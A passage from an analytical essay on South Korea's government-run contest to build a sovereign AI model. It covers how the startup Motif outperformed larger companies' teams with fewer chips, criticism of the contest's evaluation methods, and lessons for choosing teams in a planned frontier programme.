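Yet Motif built the best Korean model with no more than 768 B200s. Kan and colleagues also found that the two startups, Motif and Upstage, clearly outperformed the teams from larger companies on benchmarks, with models less than half the size. These results suggest that differences between teams mattered at least as much as the number of chips each had, though Motif might still have gained from more chips. Combining the teams could have put Motif's engineers under managers with a worse approach.

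Running both programmes could also waste money. Lee (2026), in *[COVER STORY] Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*, reports that Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University urged the government to avoid paying twice for datasets and other resources. Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University doubted that companies would use the contest's models once a stronger Korean one existed. The ministry answers that industry also needs cheaper, faster and more specialised models, so the two programmes need not duplicate each other.

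Open publication should have reduced duplicated work within the contest. All four teams released their models in July 2026, so each could study the others' designs, though not their failed experiments. The rules still required each team to train its own model from scratch.

People disagree most about the tests. Kan and colleagues object that users knew who had made each model, which may have favoured famous companies, and that the experts judged vague qualities such as "future plans" and "ecosystem impact". Bae himself said in August that the evaluation lagged behind global standards. But some Korean academics wanted less reliance on benchmarks. In *독파모 3차 평가 어떻게…전문가들 "벤치마크 다변화·사용성 구체화" 제언* (서, 2026), Lee Seung-hyun of Gachon University warns that giving a foreign ranking too much weight would direct the national budget towards doing well on it. He would measure usability by response times,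 running costs and results in real workplaces.

Both sides can be right, because they want different things from the contest. Running costs and Korean-language ability are reasonable criteria if the country wants an independent supplier for its factories and public offices. But eliminating the team with the strongest model is hard to defend if the aim is to advance capability as fast as possible.

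Elimination also hurt the losing teams. Ryu admitted that it had created a stigma, though he thought intense competition was unavoidable with so few chips. Motif could apply to other government programmes but received no special help, and Kan and colleagues think it may have to leave Korea to find money and compute. If it did, Korea would lose a good team that the government had paid to discover.

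### What the case can show about a shared pool

No merged Korean team worked on the same problem with all the chips, so nobody knows whether one would have done better than 47. Comparing the contestants' scores does not isolate the effect of dividing the government's chips, because their own resources also differed greatly. SK Telecom and LG belong to large business groups, while Motif depended heavily on outside help.

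All the teams were also behind the leading labs and could study Chinese open-weight models, though the rules barred them from using those models' trained weights. Their progress is therefore evidence about catching up rather than about how fast rivals advance the frontier.

The contest is better evidence about choosing teams. In 2025 the ministry judged five companies most promising, but a sixth, which joined after a disqualification, built the best model a few months later. The frontier programme will have to make a similar choice in early 2027 with far more money at stake. If it chooses badly, developers outside the project will need to find chips elsewhere. Korean companies plan 8.4 gigawatts of new data centres by 2029, but Kan and colleagues expect much of that capacity to go to Anthropic or OpenAI.
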